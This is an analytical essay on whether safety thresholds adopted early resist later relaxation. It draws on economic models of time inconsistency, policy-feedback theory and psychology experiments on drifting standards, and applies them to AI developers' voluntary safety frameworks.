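# Do Safety Thresholds Set Early Resist Later Relaxation? The Evidence

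## What it means for a safety threshold to be set early and to hold

A safety threshold is a stated limit or standard of proof, together with what must happen when someone crosses the limit or fails to meet the standard. Governments and companies use thresholds to limit the risks of hazardous activities. In United States aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable. Both figures come from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which examines how such limits might apply to the most advanced AI systems. A relaxation is any later change that makes a threshold easier to satisfy, including a delay, an exemption, a softer way of measuring, non-enforcement or repeal.

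People who write safety rules often hear that they should set limits early, before anyone has to give something up to comply and before an industry has grown used to working without them. Part of the reasoning is what economists call time inconsistency, where the best plan to announce now is no longer the best one to follow later. The advice is common in AI policy. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called on major AI companies to "promptly lay out" if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated safety measure if a stated capability or risk appears, as a bridge until governments finish regulating. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gave a practical reason to adopt such commitments before the danger arrives, which is that doing so "does not require agreement on whether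 major AI risks are imminent". A commitment gives people who expect the dangerous capability next year the protection they want, and it requires little of those who expect it never to arrive.

Some sources also warn against setting limits too early or too rigidly. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warned that premature red lines could handicap beneficial development. Karnofsky came to share some of this worry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post from February 2026, he called rigid commitments "a double-edged sword" because a commitment that misjudges the future makes it harder to do the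 right thing later. Evidence about whether a limit lasts therefore does not settle whether it should.

### Three senses of "early"

A threshold may be early because it does not yet cost anyone anything. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies pledge to donate part of any future profits so large that only an economic transformation could produce them. The pledge was meant to be in force before any company had a serious prospect of earning such sums. In the paper's example, a company that earned $5 trillion in 2060 would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted to the present at 10 percent a year, the obligation comes to about $65 billion if the company is certain to earn the money. If it has only a 1 percent chance, the expected cost is about $649 million, a hundredth as much.

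A threshold's binding point is the moment when the regulated party first has to give something up to keep it. This often comes before the legal start date. For example, a factory that must meet a limit in 2030 may have to order equipment in 2028.

A threshold may also be early because rivals do not yet compete on it, or do not yet know which of them it will hurt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some solutions are available only behind a "veil of ignorance" about who will gain power from advanced AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a formal model of the donation pledge, uses the same idea to define early and late clauses. Firms choose an early clause without knowing their own capabilities, and a late clause knowing everyone's. Firms in the model often had a stronger incentive to join late, and the paper concludes from this that firms that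 had joined early would have little reason to back out. A threshold can be early with respect to rivalry but late with respect to cost, as when a speed limit is expensive from its first day for a state railway with no competitors.

In a third sense, a threshold is early if people set it before they know the result it will be applied to. NASA (1969) described its flight mission rules as "preplanned decisions designed to minimize the amount of real-time rationalization required" when something went wrong. Keyser (1974), in *Apollo Experience Report*, recorded that staff had analyzed about 80 percent of the Apollo program's in-flight problems beforehand and documented responses to them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* applies the same reasoning to companies, arguing that they should say in advance what level of risk they would accept because they have strong incentives to find a risk estimate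 acceptable in hindsight.

A rule of this kind can be only a week old, since Apollo staff kept testing and rewriting theirs until lift-off. For Apollo 11, flight controllers at first considered telemetry and tracking mandatory throughout the lunar module's descent. After simulations, the planners required only adequate data for each decision to continue. This relaxation was probably sensible, since they based it on evidence and made it before anyone was in danger.

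Below, "early" means early relative to when a threshold becomes costly to meet, unless the text says otherwise. An early-set threshold is fixed well before this binding point, and a late-set threshold is fixed at or near it, often after a disaster. No natural cut-off separates the two, so the number of years between adoption and the binding point is more informative than the label.

### The parts of a threshold

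A threshold has a number, a measuring rule, a consequence, a start date and a body that can amend it. If the limit is a standard of proof, that standard replaces the number. Each part can be weakened while the rest of the text stays the same.

Suppose a factory discharges solvent into a river. From January 2030, its discharge may contain no more than 10 micrograms of solvent per liter, averaged over each day. If a day's average is higher, the factory must stop production until it fixes the fault. The national water agency can amend the limit after a public hearing.

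| Part | As adopted | Relaxed, with the other parts unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10 micrograms per liter | 15 micrograms per liter |
| Measuring rule | Average over each day | Average over each week |
| Consequence | Production stops | The factory files a report |
| Start date | January 2030 | January 2034 |
| Amending body | National agency, after a public hearing | The factory's own board, at any meeting |

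Changes to the measuring rule are easy to overlook. Suppose an agency keeps a discharge limit of 10 micrograms per liter but applies it to the weekly average instead of to each day. A factory that discharges 6 micrograms per liter on six days of the week and 30 on the seventh would have to stop production under the daily rule, but it passes under the weekly rule because its average is about 9.4. To allow the same discharge under the daily rule, the agency would have had to triple the limit in public.

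The limits for American rocket launches changed in a similar way. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast once had separate limits of 30 in a million each. A single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined then replaced them, to simplify licensing. The permitted total rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch with a debris risk of 80 in a million and almost no risk from the other two sources would now pass, when before it would have failed.

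Pressure can also distort measurements even when the rule for taking them doesn't change. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* acknowledges that a fixed limit on acceptable risk gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. The factory, for example, might take its samples at the hour when the discharge is cleanest.

The water agency can relax the consequence without amending the threshold, either by never ordering a shutdown or by exempting one named factory. Delaying the threshold relaxes its start date, and repealing it removes all five parts.

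When a factory gains the power to amend its own limit, the limit is at first unchanged, but the factory can now satisfy it by rewriting it. AI companies normally have this power over their scaling policies, also called safety frameworks, which set out capability thresholds and the safeguards they trigger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found provisions for updating in all twelve policies then published. One participant in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. The objection goes too far if it means that such a promise has no force, because breaking it may damage the company's reputation. But the promise is plainly easier to undo than one that only a legislature can amend.

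### Competitive pressure and normalization of deviance

Competitive pressure is the incentive to loosen a limit that rivals do not have to meet. If a second factory upstream, across a national border, has no solvent limit and sells the same product for less, the first factory has a reason to ask for a looser limit, regardless of the state of the river. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the same mechanism among AI developers, where one company's weaker or less verifiable triggers put pressure on the others to match them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that several developers write this pressure into their limits by measuring risk relative to competitors or making their safeguards depend on what competitors do. When one developer lowers its standards, the baseline for the others then drops too, without any change to the written limits.

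Advocates of early commitment saw this problem from the start. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which set out the idea of a scaling policy, considered the possibility that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggested a clause that would let a developer continue in some such situations if it openly declared its work no longer safe. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper also recommended "escape clauses". A company that uses one has kept to the text of its policy but now works under easier terms than the limit itself set. Using an escape clause therefore counts as a relaxation, with a note that the original text allowed it.

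Normalization of deviance occurs when people come to accept exceptions that are repeated without visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase in a study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, and the University of Chicago Press summarizes it as people slowly reclassifying as "okay" what they had classified as "not okay". *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, a paper on patient safety, describes the same pattern in workplaces where staff report failing equipment or skipped procedures, nothing bad follows, and the poor practice becomes normal.

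This kind of drift can happen without competitive pressure or any decision to change the limit. An inspector at the factory measures 12 micrograms, suspects a faulty sample and lets production continue. No fish die, and a year later nobody remarks on a reading of 12, although the limit is still 10. Competitive pressure usually leaves records, such as lobbying letters and amendments, but drift may leave none that outsiders can see until an accident brings in investigators. Histories based on published rules will tend to miss it.

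### The ideal test

A clean test of the advice would compare two groups of thresholds that face the same pressure and differ only in their date of adoption. For example, a government could randomly choose half of a hundred river districts to adopt the solvent limit in 2020 and have the rest adopt it in 2030, when factories in all the districts begin to bear the cost. It could then count how many limits in each group were still intact in 2040.

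The years a threshold has held would have to be counted from when it first constrains someone. If a limit set in 2020 does not constrain anyone until 2030, few people have a reason to attack it in the meantime, and counting those years as survival would overstate the benefit of setting limits early. Relaxations before that point need to be counted separately, because a factory that expects the limit to raise its costs may ask for an amendment in advance.

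Clean comparisons of early and late limits are rare, partly because legislators choose when to act. Those who act early may face unusually weak opposition. Those who act late often do so after a disaster, and the public anger that produced the limit may also protect it for a while. A difference in how long early and late limits last could therefore reflect political conditions when they were set more than the timing itself.

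Early limits are also often more ambitious, because an ambitious limit is easy to adopt before it constrains anyone. In a February 2026 post accompanying a revision that moved Anthropic, the AI developer, away from hard commitments, Karnofsky wrote that the first design would have been "far less ambitious" had he seen later loosening as dishonorable. This is one person's recollection, but the incentive it describes is general. Ambitious limits have more room to be loosened, so a simple count of relaxations is biased against early adoption. If an early limit of 5 micrograms is relaxed to 8 while a late limit of 10 never changes, the early limit counts as a failure and the late one as a success, even though the river is cleaner under the early limit.

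Missing records, by contrast, can make early limits look more durable than they were. When a company drops a voluntary limit before complying with it has ever been a burden, historians may find no trace of it, while limits that lasted are easy to find. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, tried to collect every public version of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks but could not recover three known versions. Developers had also replaced nine files with changed text under the same address or version label. These documents were at most about three years old and had attracted close attention, so losses among older voluntary codes are probably worse.

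### The scoring scheme

The ideal test can't be run, but the case histories can at least record the same facts in the same way. The last column of the table shows these facts for the invented factory, assuming the agency adopted the limit in 2021 and later postponed it.

| Entry | What it records | The solvent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Date set | When the threshold became official | 2021 |
| Binding point | When keeping it first cost the regulated party something | 2028, when the factory ordered a filter |
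| First relaxation | The earliest change that eased any part, even if it came before the binding point | 2029 |
| Part relaxed | Number, measuring rule, consequence, start date or amending body, and by how much | Start date, by four years |
| Who relaxed it | Legislature, regulator, court or the regulated party itself | The national agency, at the factory's request |
| Later restored | Whether and when the original terms returned | Yes, in 2034 |

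The solvent limit was set early, seven years before its binding point, and was relaxed one year after it began to bind. A threshold holds if it passes its binding point, comes under real pressure and keeps all five parts. If nobody ever had a reason to loosen it, it is untested, and its survival is little evidence about the effect of timing. Some amendments tighten one part and ease another. Zhu codes a commitment amended this way as weakened and flags it as mixed. Under the same convention here, a lower number that arrives with a four-year delay counts as a relaxation of the start date, with the lower number noted beside it.

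## Theoretical reasons to expect early thresholds to hold or give way

A threshold set early lasts only if the people who can relax it still prefer to keep it once it becomes burdensome. Economists and political scientists have proposed several reasons why those people might or might not keep it, though mostly for inflation, taxes and social programs rather than safety limits. Their arguments suggest that setting a limit early makes it easier to adopt, but that its survival depends on what else changes before and after it starts to constrain people.

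### Time inconsistency

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government can have good reason to abandon its own best plan even if its goals stay the same and nothing unexpected happens. In their example, it would be best for society if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, the best policy is to pay for dams and levees. People who foresee this build anyway, and the government then protects them. Announcing that there will be no dams does not deter them, because they know the government will want to protect the houses once they are built.

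In the formal version, a government chooses policies π₁ and π₂ in two periods, and people make decisions x₁ and x₂. Everyone agrees on a measure of welfare, S. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's decisions respond to policy, and X₁ depends partly on the policy they expect in the second period. When that period arrives, x₁ has already happened, so the government chooses π₂ to satisfy

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

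A government planning in advance would add one more term to the left side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

This term is the effect of the later policy on people's earlier decisions. It drops out once people have made those decisions, so the best plan changes.

Safety limits can have the same structure. Suppose a water agency announces a solvent limit for 2030. If factory owners expect the limit to hold, they buy filters, and by 2030 the agency can enforce it without shutting any factories. If they expect a delay, they don't buy filters, and the agency must choose between shutting factories and granting the delay. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. Economists already apply this idea to some safety rules. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists prudential regulation, which limits the risks banks take, as one of its three main examples.

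Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are simple enough for everyone to see when a policymaker departs from them, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. If safety limits had the same delay, it would also apply to relaxations, so a factory that wanted relief from this year's costs could not get it this year. This is a reason to decide every amendment early, as well as the original limit.

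### Commitment and flexibility

A rule that nobody can change is also a rule that nobody can fix. Economists worked out this trade-off in a model of inflation, which Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) sets out. Unemployment falls below its natural rate, u*, only when inflation is higher than people expected. The policymaker would like unemployment to be ku*, where k is less than 1, and puts a weight γ on avoiding inflation. If α measures how strongly surprise inflation reduces unemployment, and the policymaker can't commit, inflation settles at

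α(1 − k)u*/γ.

People come to expect this inflation, so unemployment is no lower than before. If u* is 5 percent, k is 0.8, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.25, inflation is 2 percent. Doubling γ would halve it.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, therefore proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does. But such a banker lets employment vary too much after large economic shocks, so Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation. By analogy, the ideal guardian of a safety limit would be more cautious than the public and would resist ordinary pressure, but would still relax the limit in a severe enough emergency. If the limit has never been relaxed, the guardian may be too rigid.

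Later economists looked for ways to avoid the drawback. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* found that, if shocks to employment don't persist, a government can do better by setting its inflation target below the rate it wants, with the gap equal to the amount it expects policy to slip. Similarly, a regulator who wants a limit of 10 micrograms and expects it to slip by 2 might set it at 8. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, found that a cautious banker can still help when instructions cannot cover every circumstance. Safety regulators are usually in that position, since nobody can list every emergency in advance.

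### A worked example

Suppose a firm would gain $10 million by relaxing a binding limit and would lose $P million in fines, contracts and trust by breaking its promise. In advance, the limit has a 20 percent chance of ever binding. If the firm means to keep its promise, signing early has an expected cost of 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million, compared with the full $10 million if it signs once the limit already binds. The windfall pledge was cheap to sign for the same reason.

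If the limit does bind, the 20 percent no longer matters. The firm keeps its promise only if P is at least 10, regardless of when it signed. Early timing therefore makes adoption easier but does not by itself make compliance more likely.

A firm that plans to break its promise expects to pay P instead of 10, so signing is even cheaper for it. The table shows what three firms would do if signing earned each goodwill worth 3.

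| Cost of breaking the promise (P) | Offered the promise early | Offered the promise when the limit binds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Signs (expected cost 0.4), breaks it if the limit binds | Signs (cost 2), breaks it |
| 4 | Signs (expected cost 0.8), breaks it if the limit binds | Refuses (cost 4) |
| 12 | Signs (expected cost 2), keeps it | Refuses (cost 10) |

Early signing adds a promise from the firm with a P of 12, which will keep it, and one from the firm with a P of 4, which will break it. When signing comes late, only the firm whose promise is worth least still signs. An early voluntary scheme may therefore produce more kept promises and more broken ones than a late scheme. The example also assumes that the public can't observe P. If they could, they would give no goodwill to firms that were going to break their promises.

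The gain from relaxing can also change. If competition has raised it from 10 to 20 by the time the limit binds, even the firm with a P of 12 will break its promise. A threshold becomes more likely to hold over time only if P rises faster than the gain from relaxing, or if that gain shrinks.

### How time could make a limit harder to relax

Investment is the most direct way. Suppose that complying means buying a filter for 7 and running it for 3. Before the purchase, relaxing the limit would save the firm 10. Afterwards it would save only 3, so even a promise with a P of 4 will hold. The investment reduces the temptation and leaves P unchanged, but it affects compliance in the same way as a higher P would.

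The political scientist Paul Pierson, in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), described how such investments can lock in a whole policy. He expected this mainly where people make large investments they can't easily reverse, or need to coordinate with each other. His example is public pensions. In the United States, current workers pay for current retirees, so a switch to private pensions would have made one generation pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. Ronald Reagan could not make that switch. Britain's public earnings-related pension scheme was much less mature, and Margaret Thatcher moved the country a long way toward private pensions.

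By this reasoning, a limit that requires expensive equipment should become safer from relaxation after firms have bought it. A limit that firms meet by holding back, for instance by not selling a profitable product, involves no sunk investment and gives them a continuing reason to want it removed. Even when a limit does require equipment, firms don't commit money until they order it, so setting the threshold years earlier adds no investment in the meantime. Thresholds set late gain the same protection once firms have paid to comply.

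If this mechanism works, firms that have invested should defend the limit, or at least stop attacking it, while those that haven't keep lobbying against it. Dated equipment orders and records of which firms asked for relief would help show whether this happened. Pierson warned that lock-in often shows up as an absence of conflict, so researchers also need a comparison case in which lock-in did not occur.

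Laws can also create groups that defend them, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. Pierson argued that policies give people resources and incentives to organize, and shape how they understand their interests. *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) urges analysts to ask before a policy passes whether its effects will strengthen or undermine its support. Supportive feedback can fail to develop in many ways. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) points to the original design of Social Security, the American public pension program, which began collecting taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay retirement benefits until 1942. Congress moved the start of benefits up to 1940 to strengthen the program's support.

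Safety limits have a worse version of this problem. Their costs come first and fall on a few firms, while their benefits are spread thinly over people who will never know the limit protected them. Patashnik and Zelizer note that policies with such diffuse benefits can still last if they change institutions or pay service providers, who then want to protect their income. For the solvent limit, these providers might be filter makers and testing laboratories. But they earn little from a limit that does not yet bind, so feedback too may not begin until it does. The relevant evidence is who testifies when someone proposes a relaxation, whether those groups existed before the limit, and how much of their income depends on it.

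Opponents may have had just as long to organize. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also abolished the board that had protected them from competition, so opponents could not use the board to reverse the reform. But the Tax Reform Act of 1986 left the rules for passing tax bills unchanged, and lobbyists soon won back many loopholes. Later policies can also weaken a reform that stays on the books, which Patashnik calls "smothering" (Kelman, 2008, *How to sustain reforms*), and a study that counted only repeals would miss this.

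Veto players are the people or bodies that must agree before a policy can change. Tsebelis (2000) argues in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that policy is more stable when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart. Adding a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the existing ones does not make policy more stable. Changing a statute requires only parliament's approval in Greece, but in the United States it requires the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. A company board that can amend its own limit is a single veto player.

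Veto players make a limit harder to change as it ages only if moving it into a law or a treaty adds more of them, or if the existing players move further apart politically. Tsebelis also stresses that the stability they create protects bad policies as well as good ones, so the players who can block the relaxation of a safety limit can also block its tightening.

People who want a change can sometimes go around a veto player. When French president François Mitterrand refused to sign government ordinances, the opposing majority introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not block. Tsebelis adds that when legislatures are deadlocked, judges and officials may in effect make law. So a factory that cannot get a statute amended may ask an inspector for leniency. To test whether veto players protect limits, researchers would need to compare similar limits under different amending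 bodies and count waivers and weak enforcement as well as formal amendments.

Reputation can give people a reason to keep a promise even when no law enforces it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes models in which central bankers who are free to inflate keep inflation low anyway, because doing so affects what people expect of them in future. How strong this incentive is depends on how far ahead they look. Suppose a firm would gain 10 now by breaking a promise but would then lose business worth 2 a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a permanent loss is worth 20 today, so the firm keeps its promise. If it looks only four years ahead, the loss is worth about 6.3, and the firm breaks its promise.

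Outsiders learn little from a firm's years of keeping a limit that requires no sacrifice, since an unreliable firm would have kept it too. A firm builds a reputation for reliability mainly after the limit starts to bind, when it publicly gives up something valuable to keep it. Contract losses, borrowing costs or staff departures after earlier breaches would show how large the penalty for a breach is. Attempts to hide a relaxation would also suggest that firms expect a penalty, because a firm that expected none would have less reason to hide it.

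### Why early limits might give way

The historian of science David Collingridge described a problem in controlling technology that is now called the Collingridge dilemma. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*), and by the time the need is apparent, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the harms of a new technology often become evident only as people build it into products, use it widely and come to depend on it.

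The dilemma supports the advice to act early, because opponents are weaker then, but it also gives a reason to expect that early limits will often be wrong. If later research shows that a river can safely take 20 micrograms of solvent per liter, a limit of 10 imposes costs for little benefit, and the agency has reason to raise it. The scoring scheme would count that as a relaxation, but it would not show that the agency had given in to pressure. Ignorance should also make some early limits too lax. If half of all early limits are too lax, tightening should be about as common as loosening, unless pressure pushes revisions one way.

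Distant promises also attract people who do not expect to bear the burden of keeping them. In the worked example, the firm with a P of 4 signs early because it will lose little by breaking the promise later. Patashnik and Zelizer describe a similar pattern in Congress, where lawmakers often pass symbolic laws to show support for a popular cause without facing the sacrifices that real reform requires. An official who announces a limit that takes effect in ten years may have left office by then, leaving a successor with other priorities to defend it.

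Rivals make the problem worse, since one defector can undo a limit that everyone else would have kept. Suppose three firms have promised to keep the same limit, and breaking the promise would cost them 9, 12 and 15 respectively. A firm gains 10 by breaking it while the other two comply, and 3 more for each rival that has already broken it, because those rivals take sales from firms that still comply. The first firm breaks its promise because 10 is more than 9. The second then stands to gain 13, which is more than 12, and after it defects the third stands to gain 16, which is more than 15. If breaking the promise had cost the first firm 11, all three would have complied. Anthropic has made a related argument about its own unilateral commitments. A law that applies to all three firms prevents this cascade, at least until a foreign competitor enters the market.

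### Planned adaptation

One reply to the Collingridge dilemma is planned adaptation, which means setting a limit early and deciding at the same time how to revise it. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) recommended something close to this, favoring decisions that people can reverse and correct as they learn. A regulator would set a review date, the evidence that would justify tightening or loosening the limit, and the body that decides. For the solvent limit, the law might require a review every five years and allow an increase only if independent tests on fish showed no harm at the higher level. This is similar to what economists call a contingent rule, which commits a government to a way of responding to events instead of to a single action.

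One objection to scheduled reviews is that they make limits easier to relax. Suppose a firm would lose 12 by openly breaking a promise, but only 3, through lobbying and criticism, by getting the limit loosened at a review. If a looser limit were worth 10 to the firm, it would keep to a fixed limit but try to loosen one with a review. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Can Democrats design social programs that survive?*, Patashnik suggested that lawmakers who must let some programs expire should choose those whose beneficiaries will fight for renewal, and make programs with diffuse beneficiaries as permanent as possible. Most safety limits also have diffuse beneficiaries.

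Planned adaptation is much safer if the limit stays in force when reviewers can't agree. Everyone with a veto must then accept a relaxation before it can happen, whereas if the limit expires by default, anyone with a veto can end it by refusing to renew it. Planned adaptation is safer still if the reviewers are somewhat more cautious than the public, as Rogoff's argument suggests. But even in a well-designed review, reviewers can't always tell a limit that was wrong from one that has become inconvenient. A relaxation made at a planned review counts in the same way as the use of an escape clause.

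### Predictions

If early timing itself protects a limit, limits set ten years before they bind should last longer once they bind than limits set one year before, even when the penalties and amending bodies are similar. If the worked example is right, most of that difference should disappear when penalties and amending bodies are similar. Relaxations of early limits should also bunch around the binding point, because the expected gain from relaxing a limit rises from 2 toward 10 as the chance that it will bind rises from 20 percent toward certainty.

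If the lock-in argument is right, pressure to relax a limit that requires equipment should weaken once most firms have bought it, while limits that firms meet by restricting their activity should stay vulnerable for longer. A successful repeal campaign by firms that had already invested would count against this argument. When a limit is written into a statute, the number is likely to stay the same while agencies soften the start date, the measuring rule or enforcement. Companies that can amend their own limits should be able to change any part of them. If the cascade argument is right, when one such company relaxes its limits, its closest rivals should follow fairly soon. The argument would look weak if rivals regularly kept their limits after a competitor had dropped its own.

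Limits adopted after a disaster should be strong at first and then weaken as memories fade. Patashnik and Zelizer expected opponents of the banking rules passed after the 2008 financial crisis to argue, once times were good, that the rules had outlived their purpose. Data on how long laws survive can test whether this pattern is general. If limits adopted after disasters last for decades while those set early are relaxed the first time they are challenged, public anger or the groups that formed around the limit probably matter more than the date of adoption.

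Revisions that correct honest mistakes should tighten limits as well as loosen them, following new evidence about harm, whereas revisions made under pressure should mostly loosen limits, following complaints about cost. Planned reviews are a good place to check this. If almost every review loosens the limit, even where the evidence of harm has grown stronger, the objection to planned adaptation is correct.

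## Experiments on fixing criteria before the case is known

Psychologists have tested one way of acting early, which is to fix a criterion before seeing the case it will apply to, as NASA did with its flight rules. Unlike historians of regulation, experimenters can randomly assign some people to commit early. But their participants are individuals making judgments in a single session, usually with no rivals and little at stake. None of the experiments below varied the number of years between adopting a limit and the point when it starts to bind, so they can't show whether a limit set ten years ahead outlasts one set a year ahead.

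### Committing to a standard

In a 2005 study of how people might discriminate while believing themselves fair, the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate male and female applicants for stereotypically male jobs, such as police chief. Evaluators described applicants' traits the same way regardless of gender, but the applicant's gender changed which traits they thought the job required, for example whether a police chief needed toughness more than communication skills. Committing to criteria in advance should prevent this, and Uhlmann and Cohen reported that evaluators who did so before learning the applicant's gender showed no bias.

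The bias itself did not replicate. In 2020, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, reran key parts of the 2005 work and a 2007 follow-up with a larger sample in *Creative destruction in science*. Male evaluators favored women overall, especially if the experimenters had first made them feel objective. Only female evaluators showed the old bias against women, and that result did not hold under other analyses of the data. Attitudes may have changed in the intervening 15 years. Participants who had already taken part in similar studies also tended to favor women, perhaps because they guessed what the researchers were looking for.

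Tierney and colleagues did not repeat the commitment experiment, so they did not test the remedy directly. But the 2005 result is now weak evidence for the remedy, because a larger study did not find the bias it was supposed to remove. As in the original study, participants who considered themselves highly objective tended to choose criteria that suited one gender, but this time they favored women. Committing to criteria in advance might prevent that bias too.

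A 2019 experiment by Charles Ebersole, which Tierney and colleagues reanalyzed, is better evidence. Parents and people who expected to have children judged scientific studies that compared day care with care at home. Participants who made no prior commitment rejected the methods and findings of a study that contradicted their beliefs. This bias disappeared among those who first committed to standards for judging a study's methods. The sample was large, and Ebersole had publicly recorded the prediction beforehand.

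However, the bias in this experiment came from participants' beliefs, not their wishes. Some participants thought home care was better for children but used day care or planned to, so they had reason to hope that day care was just as good. An earlier experiment had found that hope influenced such people more than belief did. Ebersole's data showed the opposite, so there was no wishful thinking for commitment to reduce.

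This matters for safety limits because the people who want to relax them usually have something to gain. A regulator may sincerely trust a familiar technology and interpret the evidence too favorably, and Ebersole's result suggests that committing to criteria beforehand would help. A factory owner may instead want a looser solvent limit because filters are expensive, and the experiment provides no evidence that commitment would help in that case.

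### Standards that drift

People can also shift a standard without deciding to. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students a series of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the rest, that share began to fall after 200 dots and reached 6 percent by the 351st. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not.

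The same thing happened when 48 students judged whether faces looked threatening, and when 84 students played members of a research ethics board. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, the board members rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieved itching.

The researchers also varied the dot experiment to see whether they could stop or reverse the drift. The participant counts below include the comparison groups.

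| Change to the dot experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warned students that blue dots would become less common | 39 | The drift remained |
| Asked students to be consistent, and offered some of them a bonus | 91 | The drift remained, but the bonus reduced it |
| Made blue dots rare suddenly for some students | 37 | The drift was about the same as with a gradual change |
| Made blue dots more common | 22 | Students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue |

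The bonus was $10 for each of the five most consistent students. On the paper's statistical measure, students who could win it drifted about 30 percent less than students given no special instructions. Students who were asked to be consistent but offered no bonus drifted about 27 percent more than those given no special instructions. With only 91 people divided among four groups, that increase may be due to chance, but asking for consistency did not reduce drift.

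In most of these experiments, people became stricter as problems became rarer, which is the opposite of relaxation. The version in which blue dots became more common is closer to normalization of deviance. By analogy, an inspector who sees more and more cloudy discharge might stop recording the milder cases. The factory's record would then understate how much its discharge had worsened, even though nobody had changed the rule. But that version involved only 22 people judging colors, so it is weak evidence about inspectors.

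Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people searching for something usually miss more targets when targets are rare, and become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. An inspector looking for hidden cracks might therefore become laxer after months without finding one, while an inspector grading visible stains might become stricter. We can't predict whether a standard will loosen or tighten just from knowing that violations have become rare.

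The students had no written definition of blue, and Levari and colleagues accepted that their questions had no objectively correct answers. The results therefore apply best to limits that depend on words such as "serious" or "unacceptable". A limit of 10 micrograms per liter, with a fixed sampling method, leaves an inspector much less to judge. The experiments suggest that good intentions and a warning are poor substitutes for a numerical rule, although they did not test one.

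### Gradual and sudden erosion

People who compare each case with recent ones may notice a slow decline less readily than a sudden one. Much writing on normalization of deviance assumes this, and a well-known experiment seemed to support it. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), 76 people played a role similar to an auditor's. They saw pictures of jars that each held about $10 in pennies, and approved or rejected an estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 percent.

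One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds before the estimates jumped to about $14. The other group saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. Both groups then judged identical inflated estimates for six rounds. Gino and Bazerman reported that the group that saw gradual increases approved 52 percent of these, while the group that saw the sudden jump approved 24 percent. In a second experiment, with 74 people, the figures over two rounds were 43 and 12 percent.

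These figures are now weak evidence, because Bazerman has disowned the paper. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint papers, Bazerman wrote that a direct replication of a representative study had not confirmed the original results, and added, "I have lost faith in the paper's claims." Bazerman also reported never having had access to the raw data, and said that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four experiments.

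Even if the result had held up, it would have been evidence about inattention more than about pressure. Participants earned 4 percent of any estimate they approved, or 56 cents on an estimate of $14. They also had a 10 percent chance of being checked, and were fined $5 if a checked estimate was too far off. The expected penalty for approving an inflated estimate was therefore 50 cents, which left an average gain of about 6 cents, a different kind of pressure from that on an inspector whose employer could lose a contract.

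Other research on gradual misconduct has produced conflicting results. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which people whose opportunities to cheat grew gradually cheated at twice the rate of those in other conditions. Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, reports on four experiments that led the researchers to reject the idea that people slide into corruption by small steps. Both concern people's own dishonesty, whereas an inspector or a board member has to notice somebody else's. The gradual and sudden versions of the dot experiment don't settle the matter either, because they measured how far a standard moved, not whether anyone noticed.

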